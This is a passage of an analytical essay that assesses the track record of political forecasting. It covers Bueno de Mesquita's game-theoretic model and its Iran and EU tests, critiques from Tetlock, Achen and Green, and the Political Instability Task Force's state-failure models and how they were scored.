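| Iran will not build a nuclear weapon | It had built none by the end of 2011, or in the decade after | Right |
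| It will make enough weapons-grade fuel to show that it could build one | It enriched uranium to about 20 percent from 2010 and 60 percent from 2021; weapons grade is about 90 percent | Wrong as worded |
| President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad will lose power | He fell out with Khamenei in 2011 and left office in 2013, after two terms | Mostly right |
| The Revolutionary Guard will gain power | Its political and economic influence grew | Right, though hard to measure |
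| The students will gain power | The government crushed the protests of 2009 and 2010 | Wrong |
| Khamenei will step down, probably in about two years | He was still supreme leader fifteen years later | Wrong |

He scores 100 percent if we count only the headline forecast about the bomb, and 50 percent if we count all six claims. Both counts are honest, but a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell which claims were counted.

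The forecast about the bomb was also the safest of the six. It predicted no change, and by 2009 the consensus was already that Iran had stopped its weapons program, as American intelligence agencies had announced in late 2007. Bueno de Mesquita said in the talk that he had briefed the agencies in August 2007 and that his results had pushed them to reconsider their earlier view, so he may deserve some credit for the consensus.

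Bueno de Mesquita's forecast about Khamenei was much riskier. He expected the regime to give way to a "pragmatic military dictatorship" and Khamenei to retire in favor of more moderate clerics. An interviewer for the Hoover Institution described him as forecasting a more secular regime by 2012. A Washington Institute analysis, written after uprisings had toppled other rulers in the region, still found little reason to think that Khamenei would go soon. The forecast of his departure was far off, although the model's best-known success was the forecast of his rise.

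In both talks and the book, the public was given forecasts in words. The phrase "on their way down in political power" lacks the precision that distinguished the model from the CIA's analysts. A fair test would require publishing the line of possible outcomes, the predicted point on it and the date along with the wording.

### What Ray and Russett concluded

In a 1996 article in the *British Journal of Political Science*, the political scientists James Lee Ray and Bruce Russett looked at a larger set of published forecasts. They argued that accurate predictions are good evidence for a theory because nobody can adjust a prediction to fit an outcome that isn't known yet. They also distinguished predictions, which depend on stated conditions, from prophecies, which don't. They concluded that accurate political prediction had "an emerging basis" in the combination of Bueno de Mesquita's model,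 the knowledge of area specialists and the theory that democracies rarely fight each other.

The abstract of *The Future as Arbiter of Theoretical Controversies* recommends the model as worth attention but gives no accuracy percentage. Bueno de Mesquita later made a much stronger claim when he told his Carnegie Council audience that academics who had reviewed his work also found it about 90 percent accurate.

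The article's notes contain some strong evidence. The consulting firm Bueno de Mesquita co-founded produced an assessment of the Soviet coup dated August 19, 1991, the day the coup began and two days before it collapsed. The timing rules out hindsight, although a random guess about whether the coup would succeed would also have had a 50% chance of being right. The firm forecast the Soviet breakup only after the coup attempt, so it had not foreseen the end of the Cold War, which had started the argument about prediction.

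Another article, on whether the United Nations would admit both Koreas, came out after the vote in September 1991, but an editor's note confirmed that the journal had accepted it beforehand. The note is a sensible way to show that the forecast preceded the vote, but it doesn't show whether the forecast preceded North Korea's announcement in May that it would apply, after years of opposing separate membership. A forecast made before that announcement would deserve far more credit than one made after it.

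### Tetlock's objections and the reply

Tetlock had already run a long study in which some 280 experts made about 28,000 forecasts. The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. In 2009 he reviewed three books on prediction for *The National Interest*, including *The Predictioneer's Game*. In a passage reprinted in Crooked Timber's *The Market for Predictions* (2009), he wrote that forecasters have to sound bold and fresh but must avoid obvious mistakes, which gives them a strong reason to stay vague.

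He praised Bueno de Mesquita for tracking the accuracy of his forecasts, which few social scientists do, and called his performance impressive. But he thought the 90 percent figure meant little by itself, because it depends on how hard the questions were, as his remark about rain in Phoenix illustrated, and it leaves out false alarms. A forecaster who always predicts war will predict every war that occurs. In the invented example of 1,000 country-years, flagging all of them would catch all 20 onsets but produce 980 false alarms.

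Tetlock also objected that beating individual experts isn't much of an achievement, because a simple average of their forecasts routinely does so. Gardner and Tetlock later added that an average often beats 80 percent or more of the people who contributed to it. A model that draws on several experts' knowledge and outperforms most of them may be doing no more than an average would.

The false-alarm objection applies when the model is used to forecast that a government will fall or a coup will succeed, but not really when it is used to forecast where a negotiation will settle, because that forecast isn't about whether an event will happen. The equivalent concern for negotiation forecasts is how far they can be from the outcome and still count as correct.

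Bueno de Mesquita answered the point about Phoenix with his list of 18 questions, but the list omits the model's answers and the outcomes. Even the years are classified, so nobody can score a forecast of the oil price, for example. Some of the questions were clearly hard. Most polls before Nicaragua's 1990 election favored the Sandinista president, Daniel Ortega, who lost, so a correct forecast would have been impressive. But the list shows only that the CIA used the model on important and sometimes uncertain matters.

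His stronger answer was that he and others had published hundreds of forecasts in peer-reviewed journals and books, generally before the outcomes were known, and that Tetlock had ignored them. This complaint is fair, since critics who want to test the forecasts themselves ought to look at the published ones. He cited 13 publications as examples, nine of which he had written or co-written. At least one was a conference paper, not a journal article. He didn't provide a table of what each publication forecast and what happened, although that would have settled much of the dispute. Peer review can't replace that comparison because, as he acknowledged in the Cato Unbound debate, reviewers can't judge a forecast's accuracy while the outcome is unknown.

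Bueno de Mesquita called the point about averaging "the telling challenge". He first replied that beating experts still matters because governments rely on them. That is a good practical argument, but an agency can average its experts' forecasts at almost no cost. He then cited his book's forecasts about Pakistan and Copenhagen but didn't compare them with an average of experts' forecasts on the same questions. The rest of his answer relied on tests using past data about regime change and European Union decisions.

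The economist Robin Hanson complained in 2011 that Bueno de Mesquita had never entered an open contest against forecasters of other kinds. Bueno de Mesquita replied that in 2003 the Defense Threat Reduction Agency had tested about six quantitative methods on the same questions about al-Qaeda's tactics and targets over two years, and that his had won and cost the least. In Cato Unbound's *Forecasting Tournaments Should Cast a Wider Net*, Hanson objected that the rivals had probably all relied on a single analytical tool, the style that did worst in Tetlock's study. He added that the journal record could count as a contest only if other forecasters could have known in advance which topics to address and when.

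Gardner and Tetlock proposed that a neutral body run the test, announce the scoring rules beforehand and make all the data public. Their example was the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies. Bueno de Mesquita agreed at once, and said he had already given Tetlock dozens of his students' forecasts for comparison. In Cato Unbound's *IARPA and Open Testing Methods* (2011), he asked only whether the questions would suit his method. He wrote that it can handle yes-or-no questions, but that these "tend to be uninteresting" because they leave no room for compromise.

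## Contests on shared data against simple rules

Several research teams had already run something close to the neutral contest that Gardner and Tetlock wanted, using decisions of the European Union (EU). They gave their models the same expert scores for the same decisions and measured how far each forecast was from the outcome. They also tested simple rules such as the weighted mean, so they could tell whether game theory added anything to the experts' scores.

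### The data and the scoring

Schneider, Finke and Bailer (2010), in *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, describe how researchers gathered the main dataset. They chose 66 proposals for EU laws that the Council of Ministers, where member governments vote, discussed in 1999 and 2000. A proposal qualified if a daily news service on EU affairs had mentioned it and an expert confirmed that it was at least mildly controversial. They then interviewed more than 150 experts, mostly officials who had followed the negotiations, for an average of 100 minutes each.

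The experts divided the proposals into 162 issues. On each issue they placed the players' positions on a scale from 0 to 100, with the two most extreme positions at the ends. The players were the 15 member governments, the European Commission and the European Parliament. The experts also scored salience, meaning how much each issue mattered to each player. To measure influence, the modelers mostly relied on the voting rules, counting how often a player's vote would turn a losing coalition into a winning one.

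A forecast's error is its distance from the outcome in points, so a forecast of 45 for an issue settled at 60 has an error of 15. The mean error rises if the worst misses get worse, but the median error, which is the middle one when the errors are ranked by size, doesn't change.

The points don't mean the same thing on every issue. Only 20 of the 162 issues had a natural scale, such as a sum of money. On 109, the experts had turned a ranked list of options into numbers, and the other 33 had just two options, at 0 and 100. If the outcome was always one of the two options on those 33 issues and was spread evenly between 0 and 100 on the rest, a rule that always answered 50 would miss by about 30 points on average. That is roughly what a forecaster with no knowledge would score.

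The researchers collected the outcomes along with the inputs, so this was not a live test. But every model was scored the same way on the same cases, and no team could blame a bad result on an unlucky choice of cases.

### From a narrow win to a clear loss

In 1994, Bueno de Mesquita and Frans Stokman published an earlier and much smaller contest on EU decisions. One issue was how many years to wait before applying emission standards to medium-sized cars. Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark and Luxembourg wanted 4 years, France, Italy and the United Kingdom wanted 10, and Belgium, Ireland and Greece wanted 7. The expected-utility model's forecast was 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the governments were willing to negotiate a little longer. The governments settled on 8.83 years.

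The weighted mean of the same inputs is about 7.4 years, which missed the outcome by 24 points on a scale from 4 to 10 years. The model's two forecasts missed by 8 and 4 points. The model clearly did better here, although having two forecasts helped.

Over the whole 1994 dataset, Bueno de Mesquita's model did as well as or slightly better than the two main alternatives. One was the weighted mean, which the EU researchers call the compromise model. The other was an exchange model, in which governments trade concessions on one issue for concessions on another. The differences were not statistically significant, though Bueno de Mesquita later wrote that the 1994 tests had shown an advantage for his model.

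The contest on all 162 issues appeared in 2006 in *The European Union Decides*, a book edited by Robert Thomson, Stokman, Christopher Achen and Thomas König. Some of its models followed the EU's formal rules about who proposes and who votes when. Others ignored most of the rules and concentrated on bargaining, and a few combined the two. In the concluding chapter, *Evidence with insight*, Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén (2006) report that the weighted mean gave the best forecasts. Bueno de Mesquita's model did only a bit better than the models based on formal rules, and much worse than the weighted mean and the exchange model. Schneider and his colleagues attribute the model's earlier success to "statistical good fortune" in a small sample.

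Achen, a political scientist at Princeton, scored the models in the chapter *Evaluating political decision-making models*. He found that the weighted mean did at least as well as every more complex model in the book. On these decisions, the expected-utility model's thousands of calculations made its forecasts worse.

Achen also gave the weighted mean some theoretical support by showing that, under certain assumptions, it approximates the Nash bargaining solution from game theory, which picks the settlement with the largest product of everyone's gains. But Golub (2020, *Power in the European Union*) points out that a plain average of the positions, ignoring influence and salience, was just as accurate. The weighted mean typically missed by 17 to 27 points, depending on the voting rule and the procedure. Achen had argued that a model should beat very simple baselines, and Golub calls the weighted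 mean "a failure" by that test too.

The plain average's success suggests that most of the useful information was in the positions. The influence scores look especially weak. According to Golub, every study has found that governments with more votes do no better, or even do worse, at getting outcomes they like. Asking experts for the scores might not have helped. When researchers asked 18 experts to rate the power of EU institutions from 0 to 100, their answers for the Commission under one procedure ranged from 10 to 100, and for the Parliament from 0 to 75. These experts disagreed about an input, although Bueno de Mesquita has said that experts who disagree about outcomes can still agree on the inputs.

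### The new model

Bueno de Mesquita published a new model in his 2009 book and tested it on the EU data in his 2011 article. The model adds a fourth input, which he calls resolve or flexibility. A player who scores 0 won't compromise, and one who scores 100 would accept any settlement to get a deal.

In the new model, players don't know whether a rival is a hawk, which would rather coerce others than compromise, or a dove. They also don't know whether it would fight back under pressure or give in. The program starts each belief at 50 percent and updates it as the bargaining goes on. A proposal counts as credible if the other side would give in to coercion, or if the proposal asks that side to move no further than its flexibility allows. The forecast is itself an average, the weighted mean of the credible proposals, averaged again over neighboring rounds.

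The table shows errors in points when every player has equal influence.

| | 9 issues: median | 9 issues: mean | 162 issues: median | 162 issues: mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New model | 7.7 | 8.9 | 12.7 | 22.8 |
| Old model | 18.5 | 21.5 | 20.5 | 30.2 |
| Weighted mean | 12.5 | 11.8 | 14.4 | 22.5 |

The old model was less accurate than the weighted mean on both sets of issues and by both measures. Its mean error on the full set was 30.2, about what always answering 50 would give under the assumptions above. Half of its forecasts missed by more than 20 points, so if "on target" meant within 20 points, the model would have been on target about half the time, compared with 90 percent in the CIA's review. The CIA's review used different questions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that those questions were easier for the model or that the review allowed a generous margin.

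The new model did best on the nine issues for which experts had estimated flexibility, where its mean error was 2.9 points lower than the weighted mean's. With so few issues, each mean error is uncertain by about 3 points, so chance could easily have produced the difference.

For the other 162 issues, Bueno de Mesquita had no flexibility scores and gave every player 50. To measure the effect, he did the same for the nine issues that had scores, and the new model's mean error rose from 8.9 to 22.2. He concludes that the test on the full set puts his model at a serious disadvantage. That is a reasonable inference, but without the actual scores the model also did much worse than the weighted mean, whose error was 11.8. The case for the new model therefore depends heavily on the flexibility scores for nine issues.

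The article doesn't say when the experts gave those scores, and an expert who knows how a negotiation ended may find it hard to judge how stubborn each government had seemed beforehand. It also reports no test of a simple rule that uses the fourth input, such as a weighted mean in which stubborn players count for more, so the improvement could come from the extra information rather than the game theory.

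On the full set, the new model and the weighted mean practically tied. The new model's typical error was a little smaller, but its large errors offset this advantage. The tie depends on giving all players equal influence. With the influence scores from the 2006 study, the weighted mean had lower median error (14.0 against 16.2) and mean error (23.7 against 25.8). Bueno de Mesquita justifies equal influence by saying that the EU treats its members with roughly equal respect. He also notes that equal influence generally fits the outcomes better, but nobody could have known that before seeing them.

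The new model's forecast was identical to the weighted mean on 63 of the 162 issues. For the other 99, Bueno de Mesquita ran a regression that keeps only the forecasts that help explain the outcomes, and it kept the weighted mean and dropped the new model. He accepts that Achen's finding holds for EU decisions in general. He had earlier written in *Judging Judgment* that the new model outperformed the large set of alternatives in the 2006 study, a much stronger claim than these results support.

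### Whether the EU is a fair test

Bueno de Mesquita's main defense is that he built his models for disputes in which players can coerce each other. EU governments negotiate constantly, so one that gives way today can expect a favor later. He had made this point in 2004 in *Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles*, where he also praised the comparison as rigorous and said such tests were exceptionally rare in political science.

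The people who ran the contest largely agree with him about the EU. Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén write that officials there see consensus as the right way to decide, even when a majority could outvote the rest, and that frequent threats would destroy that habit. They add that the data cover only proposals that ended in a decision, and threats may have mattered most for those that the Commission withdrew or the governments postponed.

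To test the new model under more suitable conditions, Bueno de Mesquita picked out 37 issues on which the EU had no existing policy to fall back on, because he expected tougher bargaining there. The new model's mean error was 16.9, compared with 19.4 for the weighted mean, and their median errors were 8.2 and 8.6. The weighted median had the lowest median error, at 5.0. On 111 issues that the 2006 study had classed as new, the new model's mean error was 0.4 points lower than the weighted mean's, and its median error was 1.6 points lower. The regressions favored the new model on both subsets, including when he left out the issues on which it matched the weighted mean.

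These results are encouraging for the new model but are not strong evidence. He chose the subsets for a theoretical reason, which is much better than choosing them by their results, but he did so years after the outcomes were known. On the 37 issues, each mean error is uncertain by 4 or 5 points, more than the gap between the two methods.

The old model's results also count against the explanation. If the EU's cooperative habits were the reason it failed in 2006, it should have done better on the 37 less cooperative issues. Its median error fell by half, to 10.0, but the weighted mean's median error fell by a similar proportion, so these issues were probably easier to predict. The old model's mean error hardly changed, at 29.4.

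The defense may still be right, because EU data can't show how the models compare with a weighted mean in a civil war or a hostile takeover. But a client would need to know in advance which disputes suit the model, and Bueno de Mesquita counted the 1994 contest in its favor even though that contest was also about EU decisions. He writes that tests in more diverse settings are needed to judge which models work best where.

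### Later comparisons

Schneider, Finke and Bailer tested four versions of the Nash bargaining solution on the same 162 issues. The best version, which took salience into account, had a mean error of 19.5, about 3 points lower than both the weighted mean and the new model had in Bueno de Mesquita's test. He acknowledged the improvement but noted that they hadn't reported median errors. This is the best sign in the EU research that a theoretical model can predict slightly better than an average.

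Counting exact hits changed the ranking. A version that used voting power had a mean error of 25.5, but its forecast matched the outcome exactly on 58 issues, while the version with the lowest mean error matched on only 31. Within a margin of 10 points, the two were nearly even, at 74 and 73 issues, or about 45 percent. A reader therefore needs to know the scoring rule to tell which model is better. Similarly, the CIA's model and analysts tied on one standard but not on the other.

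Forecasting success was also weak evidence about how bargaining works. The weighted mean assumes that a player who cares more about an issue gets more of what it wants. Schneider, Finke and Bailer concluded that such a player gets less, because it makes larger concessions. Both ideas produced some of the better forecasts in these contests. A model could therefore forecast fairly well and still recommend the wrong move to someone trying to change an outcome, which Bueno de Mesquita calls the ultimate application of his work.

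Errors in the data may also have distorted the rankings. Slapin argued that such errors could explain why models based on formal rules did worse than the weighted mean. Leinaweaver and Thomson (2014) agree that measurement error is important but say his result depends on an unrealistic assumption. Averages are less sensitive to bad inputs than long chains of calculation, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. That may favor the weighted mean in a contest, but a government that uses a model will usually have imperfect inputs too.

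### Rebuilding the old model

Bueno de Mesquita never published the old model's computer code, because his former firm owned it. He said he had explained the mathematics in enough papers and books for anyone to build something close. Scholz, Calbert and Smith (2011), three scientists at Australia's defense research organization, pieced the program together from publications going back to 1980. In *Unravelling Bueno De Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, they reported finding significant errors and unclear passages as they did so.

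They tested their version on the car emissions example. The 1994 study had published graphs of what selected countries expected to gain or lose by challenging each of the others. On the graphs for Belgium and France, every country fell in the same quadrant as in the original, so both versions agreed on who expected to gain from a challenge. The published graph for the Netherlands matched their results for Luxembourg instead, so they concluded that the published graph was wrong.

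This is a partial success, because a quadrant is a loose standard and the same program gave "wildly different results" on another case, which Bueno de Mesquita had published in 1997. The graduate student Manuel Orozco had succeeded with other forecasts, but an outsider cannot check the model from a published description that works for one example and not for the next.

The rebuilt program was also unstable. To match the emissions example, Scholz and colleagues set the probability that the status quo continues at 1. When they changed it to 0.5, Bueno de Mesquita's default, Greece and Belgium moved to different quadrants. The forecast also changed from round to round. After the first round, the median position was 8.4 years. It was 9.9 after each of the next four rounds, and then 7.4, 8.8 and 9.6. The actual outcome was 8.83, so the forecast's accuracy depended on when the program stopped.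 The original program may have had a better stopping rule than the one Scholz and colleagues could reconstruct. The mean position stayed between 7.3 and 7.6 over the same eight rounds.

They concluded that it would be too early to build the model into other software. The newer model is more accessible because Bueno de Mesquita has put versions of it online for students and researchers.

### Game theorists against role-players

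Kesten Green, who had criticized the CIA's accuracy figure, also tested whether game theorists could forecast real conflicts. In his first experiment, reported in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002), he collected 99 forecasts about six conflicts from 21 game theorists. He compared them with forecasts from people who used only their own judgment and from role-playing, in which participants acted out the dispute and their decision became the forecast. The game theorists' forecasts were more accurate than unaided judgment but less accurate than role-playing.

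*Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, a commentary on the experiment, judged that biases in the design had favored the game theorists and that their lead over unaided judgment might be illusory. Role-playing had about half the error rate of unaided judgment and came out ahead in five of the six conflicts. According to the commentary, more than 1,100 people took part.

Green (2004) extended the work to eight conflicts in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* and confirmed the suspicion raised in the commentary.

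| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Game theorists | 102, from 23 people | 31% |
| Students using their own judgment | 357 | 32% |
| Role-playing | 105 | 62% |

The game theorists forecast no more accurately than students. Role-playing produced correct forecasts twice as often, possibly because the participants had to respond to each other's moves instead of imagining them. The result is less certain than it looks from the number of forecasts, because they cover only eight conflicts and forecasts about the same conflict tend to be right or wrong together.

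Green's experiments weaken the assumption that game theory improves a forecast just because the dispute involves strategy. They don't show that Bueno de Mesquita's program would have lost to the role-players, because Green tested people trained in game theory, and they didn't have an area specialist's scores for every player. A direct test would compare forecasts from the program, the role-players and the weighted mean for the same conflicts, all made before anyone knew the outcomes.

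## Tests that model builders ran on past events

The contest on European Union decisions compared several models on the same past cases, but builders of instability models mostly tested their own work. They collected past crises, searched for conditions that had preceded them, and counted how many of those crises the finished model would have flagged. The figures depend on which stable countries the builders used for comparison and how much they already knew about the outcomes.

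### The first models of state failure

The State Failure Task Force, later renamed the Political Instability Task Force, began work at the request of Vice President Al Gore. Its first model covered 113 crises between 1957 and 1994. Because crises are rare, the group borrowed a method that medical researchers use to study uncommon diseases. It matched each crisis with three randomly chosen cases of countries that stayed stable, 339 in all, and compared conditions two years before the crisis. The government required the group to exclude the United States from all its analyses.

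The members began with about 600 possible inputs. They cut these to 75 that seemed relevant and had decent data, and then to the 31 that individually best separated crises from stable cases. The best combination had three inputs: infant mortality, openness to international trade and the level of democracy. It correctly classified about two-thirds of the crises and about two-thirds of the stable cases.

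In 1998 the group reported a second round with 127 crises, new stable cases and three statistical techniques. The same three inputs performed best, with about the same accuracy. This was encouraging, because a result that depended on a few odd cases would probably have changed. But most of the crises were the same as before, so the second round was a weak test of how well the model would predict new ones.

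Two-thirds was also a modest score, since always answering "stable" would have been right 75 percent of the time in that sample. In the invented example of 1,000 country-years with 20 onsets, a model that is right about two-thirds of each group would catch about 13 onsets and raise about 327 false alarms, so about 4 percent of its alarms would be correct.

### King and Zeng's critique

Gary King of Harvard and Langche Zeng of George Washington University published the first independent scholarly evaluation, *Improving Forecasts of State Failure*, in 2001. They concluded that the Task Force's methods made its forecast probabilities too large and biased its findings about causes, and that its claims of forecasting performance were exaggerated. They also called its data the best and most carefully collected on the subject. Robert Bates, a member of the Task Force, had suggested the project,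 and the group supplied its data and sent written comments.

The probabilities were too large because of the matched sample. Crises made up a quarter of that sample but less than 2 percent of real country-years. A model fitted to the sample treats a crisis as something that happens a quarter of the time, so its probabilities describe a far more dangerous world than the real one. The correction uses odds, meaning the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

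```
real odds = sample odds × [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − s) / s]
```

Here b is the real-world base rate of crises and s is their share of the sample. The Task Force flagged a country when the model's probability exceeded 0.26. King and Zeng calculated that this cut-off corresponded to a real probability of 0.016. Their conversion implies a base rate of about 1.6 percent, which can be used to correct the model's other probabilities.

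| Probability from the matched sample | Corrected probability |
| --- | --- |
| 26% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 4.5% |
| 80% | 16% |
| 90% | 30% |

These are big differences for anyone who has to act on the forecast. A government might start planning an evacuation if a country had an 80 percent chance of collapse, but probably not if the chance were 16 percent.

The correction doesn't change how the countries rank by risk, though, because it lowers every probability by the same rule. The error would not have affected an analyst who used the model only to decide which countries to watch first.

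The cut-off raised another problem, because it implies a judgment about how much worse it is to miss a crisis than to raise a false alarm. If a miss is C times as bad, forecasters should flag a country when its probability of crisis is higher than 1/(1 + C). A miss that is three times as bad gives a cut-off of 25 percent. The Task Force's cut-off of 1.6 percent makes sense only if a miss is about 60 times as bad. King and Zeng suspected that the group may have meant to use a ratio of 3, since its cut-off on the newer data was 25 percent.

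A ratio of 60 isn't necessarily wrong, because statistics alone can't settle how many false alarms a government should accept to predict one more war. King and Zeng remarked that people living in the countries at risk might find 60 too low, and they suggested surveying policymakers about the ratios they would choose.

They also built their own model from the Task Force's data. It used neural networks (flexible statistical models that can pick up complicated combinations of conditions), averaged the results of several networks, added inputs and handled missing data more carefully. It outperformed even the corrected Task Force model, however heavily missed failures were weighted against false alarms. They roughly ranked correcting for the sample as the most important improvement, followed by the neural networks. They still considered forecasting state failure highly uncertain.

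### The four-input model

The Task Force used King and Zeng's correction in its later work, including the model published in 2010. Goldstone and colleagues started from the 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003. They dropped those that lacked reliable data from two years earlier, either because the episode began too early or because the country was too new, which left 117 onsets. They matched each onset with three stable cases from the same region and year, 351 in all.

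For an onset in sub-Saharan Africa in 1969, for example, the model builders randomly picked three countries in the region that had been free of instability at least from 1965 to 1971. They then compared these with the country where the onset occurred, using data from 1967 for all four. They drew three separate sets of stable cases this way and got nearly the same results with each. But they compared every set with the same 117 onsets, so the repetition couldn't show how well the model would do on other onsets.

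The most important input is regime type, which has five categories. A full autocracy has no real contest for the top office and represses political participation, while a full democracy has free elections and open, well-established participation. Partial autocracies and partial democracies fall between them. The fifth category is a partial democracy with factionalism, where rival blocs fight for narrow interests and refuse to compromise. Goldstone and colleagues give Venezuela in the early 2000s and Thailand before its 2006 coup as examples.

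An odds ratio is the factor by which a condition multiplies the odds of an onset when the other inputs stay the same.

| Condition | Compared with | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial democracy with factionalism | Full autocracy | 37 |
| Partial autocracy | Full autocracy | 6.4 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | Full autocracy | 6.2 |
| Full democracy | Full autocracy | 2.7 (could be chance) |
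| Armed conflict in four or more neighboring countries | Three or fewer | 22 |
| High infant mortality (75th percentile) | Low (25th percentile) | 6.6 |
| Heavy state discrimination against a minority | None | 1.9 |

The statistical method compares the countries within each matched group of four. Suppose that one of the four is a partial democracy with factionalism, the other three are full autocracies, and they are otherwise alike. Their odds are in the proportion 37 to 1 to 1 to 1, so the model gives the factional democracy a probability of 37/40, or about 92 percent, of being the one with the onset. That figure assumes that exactly one of the four will have an onset. The researchers knew this because they had built the groups that way, but a forecaster with four real countries doesn't know how many will have one.

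To turn the scores into yes-or-no forecasts, Goldstone and colleagues ranked the 468 cases by score and chose a cut-off that gave about the same error rate for onsets and stable cases. The model correctly classified 80.3 percent of the onsets and 81.8 percent of the stable cases, which is the source of the headline figure of "over 80% accuracy". Accuracy was about 88 percent for sudden regime changes and about 80 percent for civil wars.

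These rates mean the model caught 94 onsets, missed 23 and raised 64 false alarms. As in the invented example, the share of alarms that were correct, 59 percent in the matched sample, would fall to about 8 percent at the real base rate.

Goldstone and colleagues also tested a model using the inputs from Fearon and Laitin's civil war model on nearly the same sample. It classified about 71 percent of each group correctly, 10 points less than the Task Force model. The gap was similar for civil wars alone. The comparison favors the Task Force, because Fearon and Laitin had not chosen their inputs to do well on these cases or to forecast two years ahead. Still, 10 points is a large lead for a model with only four inputs.

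Some of the Task Force's choices could have raised its score. It tried many inputs and kept those that best separated the onsets from the stable cases. It also tried several ways of measuring conflict in neighboring countries and chose the threshold of four because it gave the highest accuracy. Only 11 of the 117 onsets occurred in countries above that threshold, so the odds ratio of 22 is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 3 to 142.

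The stable cases were also unusually clear-cut, since each country had to stay free of instability for four years after the year its data came from. Real forecasters can't leave out countries that will become unstable a little later.

The final model's simplicity works in its favor, because a model with four inputs can't fit the quirks of a sample as easily as one with 40. The Task Force also tried neural networks, which had helped King and Zeng, but found that they did not forecast substantially better than ordinary regression.

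Goldstone and colleagues posted their data, analysis script and lists of the model's hits and misses, so other researchers could repeat all of their work.

### Whether factionalism already includes violence

The model's strongest input, its regime categories, was open to a different kind of objection. The categories come from Polity, a dataset that scores countries' political institutions. Earlier researchers had used Polity to argue that regimes in the middle of its scale, between democracy and autocracy, are especially prone to civil war. Vreeland (2008), in *The Effect of Political Regime on Civil War*, pointed out that some parts of the scale include a category for factional politics, which the coding rules described as "intense, hostile, and frequently violent". Under those rules, extreme factionalism could take the form of civil war.

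When Vreeland removed those parts from the scale, the link between middling regimes and civil war disappeared. He concluded that the earlier finding mainly reflected political violence preceding civil war, which is much less surprising than a finding about institutions.

The objection is serious for the Task Force's model because its riskiest category is defined by factionalism. Goldstone and colleagues tested it by adding separate measures of civil violence and protest, from another dataset, to the model's four inputs. If factionalism had only been a proxy for unrest, its odds ratio should have dropped sharply once the model included a direct measure of unrest. The odds ratios for the regime types and the model's accuracy barely changed. They concluded that the category captures a kind of relationship among political elites rather than violence itself.

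This is a good reply, but it depends on the other dataset recording the same violence that Polity's coders had in mind. If that dataset missed the intimidation of voters in small towns, for example, the test couldn't remove its effect from the factionalism score.

The category's overlap with violence mainly undermines the claim that institutions, and not violence, explain the wars. It may not matter for forecasting, since a forecaster should use street fighting in 1967 if it helps to predict a civil war in 1969.

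The date of the coding matters more for a forecaster. Someone who codes a country's politics years later may know that a civil war followed, and so may more readily see the earlier quarrels as factional. Adding a measure of unrest can't rule this out. The best check is to use scores that coders assigned before the outcome.

### The test on 1995 to 2004

Goldstone and colleagues also tested the model on all eligible countries, not just the matched sample. They imagined an analyst who had the model in 1994 and used it to rank these countries by risk for each of the next ten years. They left out countries with fewer than half a million people, those less than two years old and those already in an episode of instability.

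The model builders ran the test one year at a time. They estimated the weights of the four inputs from sample data up to 1994, applied them to each country's conditions in 1993 and ranked the countries by their risk of an onset in 1995. Then they added the data for 1995, re-estimated the weights and used conditions in 1994 to rank the countries for 1996. They continued in this way through 2004 and counted a country as flagged if it was in the fifth of countries with the highest risk.

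| | Onset followed | No onset followed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top quintile | 18 | 233 | 251 |
| Other countries | 3 | 992 | 995 |
| Total | 21 | 1,225 | 1,246 |

The model had flagged the countries where 18 of the 21 onsets occurred, a hit rate of 86 percent. Its accuracy was 81 percent (1,010 of 1,246 cases), and its precision, the share of flagged cases that had onsets, was 7 percent (18 of 251). Always forecasting stability would have been 98 percent accurate. Goldstone and colleagues reported the 86 percent hit rate and said the model had classified 81 percent of the stable cases correctly. They concluded that the model had done just as well as on the matched sample.

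However, the 81 percent accuracy for stable cases is almost no evidence of the model's skill. Flagging a fifth of the country-years leaves four-fifths unflagged, and because onsets are so rare, nearly all of those will turn out stable. A random ranking would have classified about 80 percent of the stable cases correctly. Flagging a fifth also nearly fixed the overall accuracy in advance, which would have been 78 percent if the model had missed all 21 onsets and just under 82 percent if it had caught them all.

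The informative result is that 18 of the 21 onsets occurred in the fifth of countries that the model flagged, when a random fifth would have included about four. In a typical year, the model flagged 25 of about 125 countries, and about two of the 25 then had an onset. The chance of an onset was 7 percent for a flagged country and 0.3 percent for the others, a ratio of more than 20 to 1.

An agency could use this list to decide which 25 countries to study closely, where to send aid or which contingency plans to update, because these steps do little harm if a country stays stable. But 93 percent of the warnings would be false alarms for that year, too many to justify drastic action in any one country.

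Some of the false alarms were probably early warnings. The top tenth of the ranking contained about 125 country-years and 14 of the 21 onsets, a risk of about 11 percent a year. A country that stayed at that level would have a 45 percent chance of an onset within five years and a 70 percent chance within ten. This fits a separate estimate by Goldstone and colleagues that almost half of the countries entering the top tenth had an onset within five years and nearly 70 percent within ten.

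The model is much worse at predicting when trouble will start than at identifying which countries are at risk. It still classified about 75 percent of cases correctly with data from four years before the onset instead of two. Infant mortality and regime type usually change slowly, so a country can stay near the top of the list for a long time without trouble starting.

### How new the test cases were

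Goldstone and colleagues called this an out-of-sample, or held-out, test. That is true of the weights, which they always estimated from earlier years, but not of the choice of inputs. They selected the four inputs, the five regime categories and the threshold of four neighbors by studying onsets through 2003, which covers nine of the ten test years.

The Task Force's defense was that only 200 of the 1,246 country-years had been in the original sample. But nearly all the others were stable country-years, which are common. The Task Force had used 17 of the 21 onsets to develop the model. An analyst in 1994 or 1995 could not have used the four-input model, because it did not exist yet. The Task Force's best model at the time had three inputs and was right about two-thirds of the time. The improvement to 80 percent came from years of further research, during which the outcomes of the late 1990s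 became known.

Only four of the onsets were new: a revolutionary war in Guinea in 2000 and onsets in Iran, Thailand and Yemen in 2004. The Task Force identified them when it updated its data in 2006. The model ranked Guinea, Iran and Yemen in the top quintile but missed the ethnic war in Thailand.

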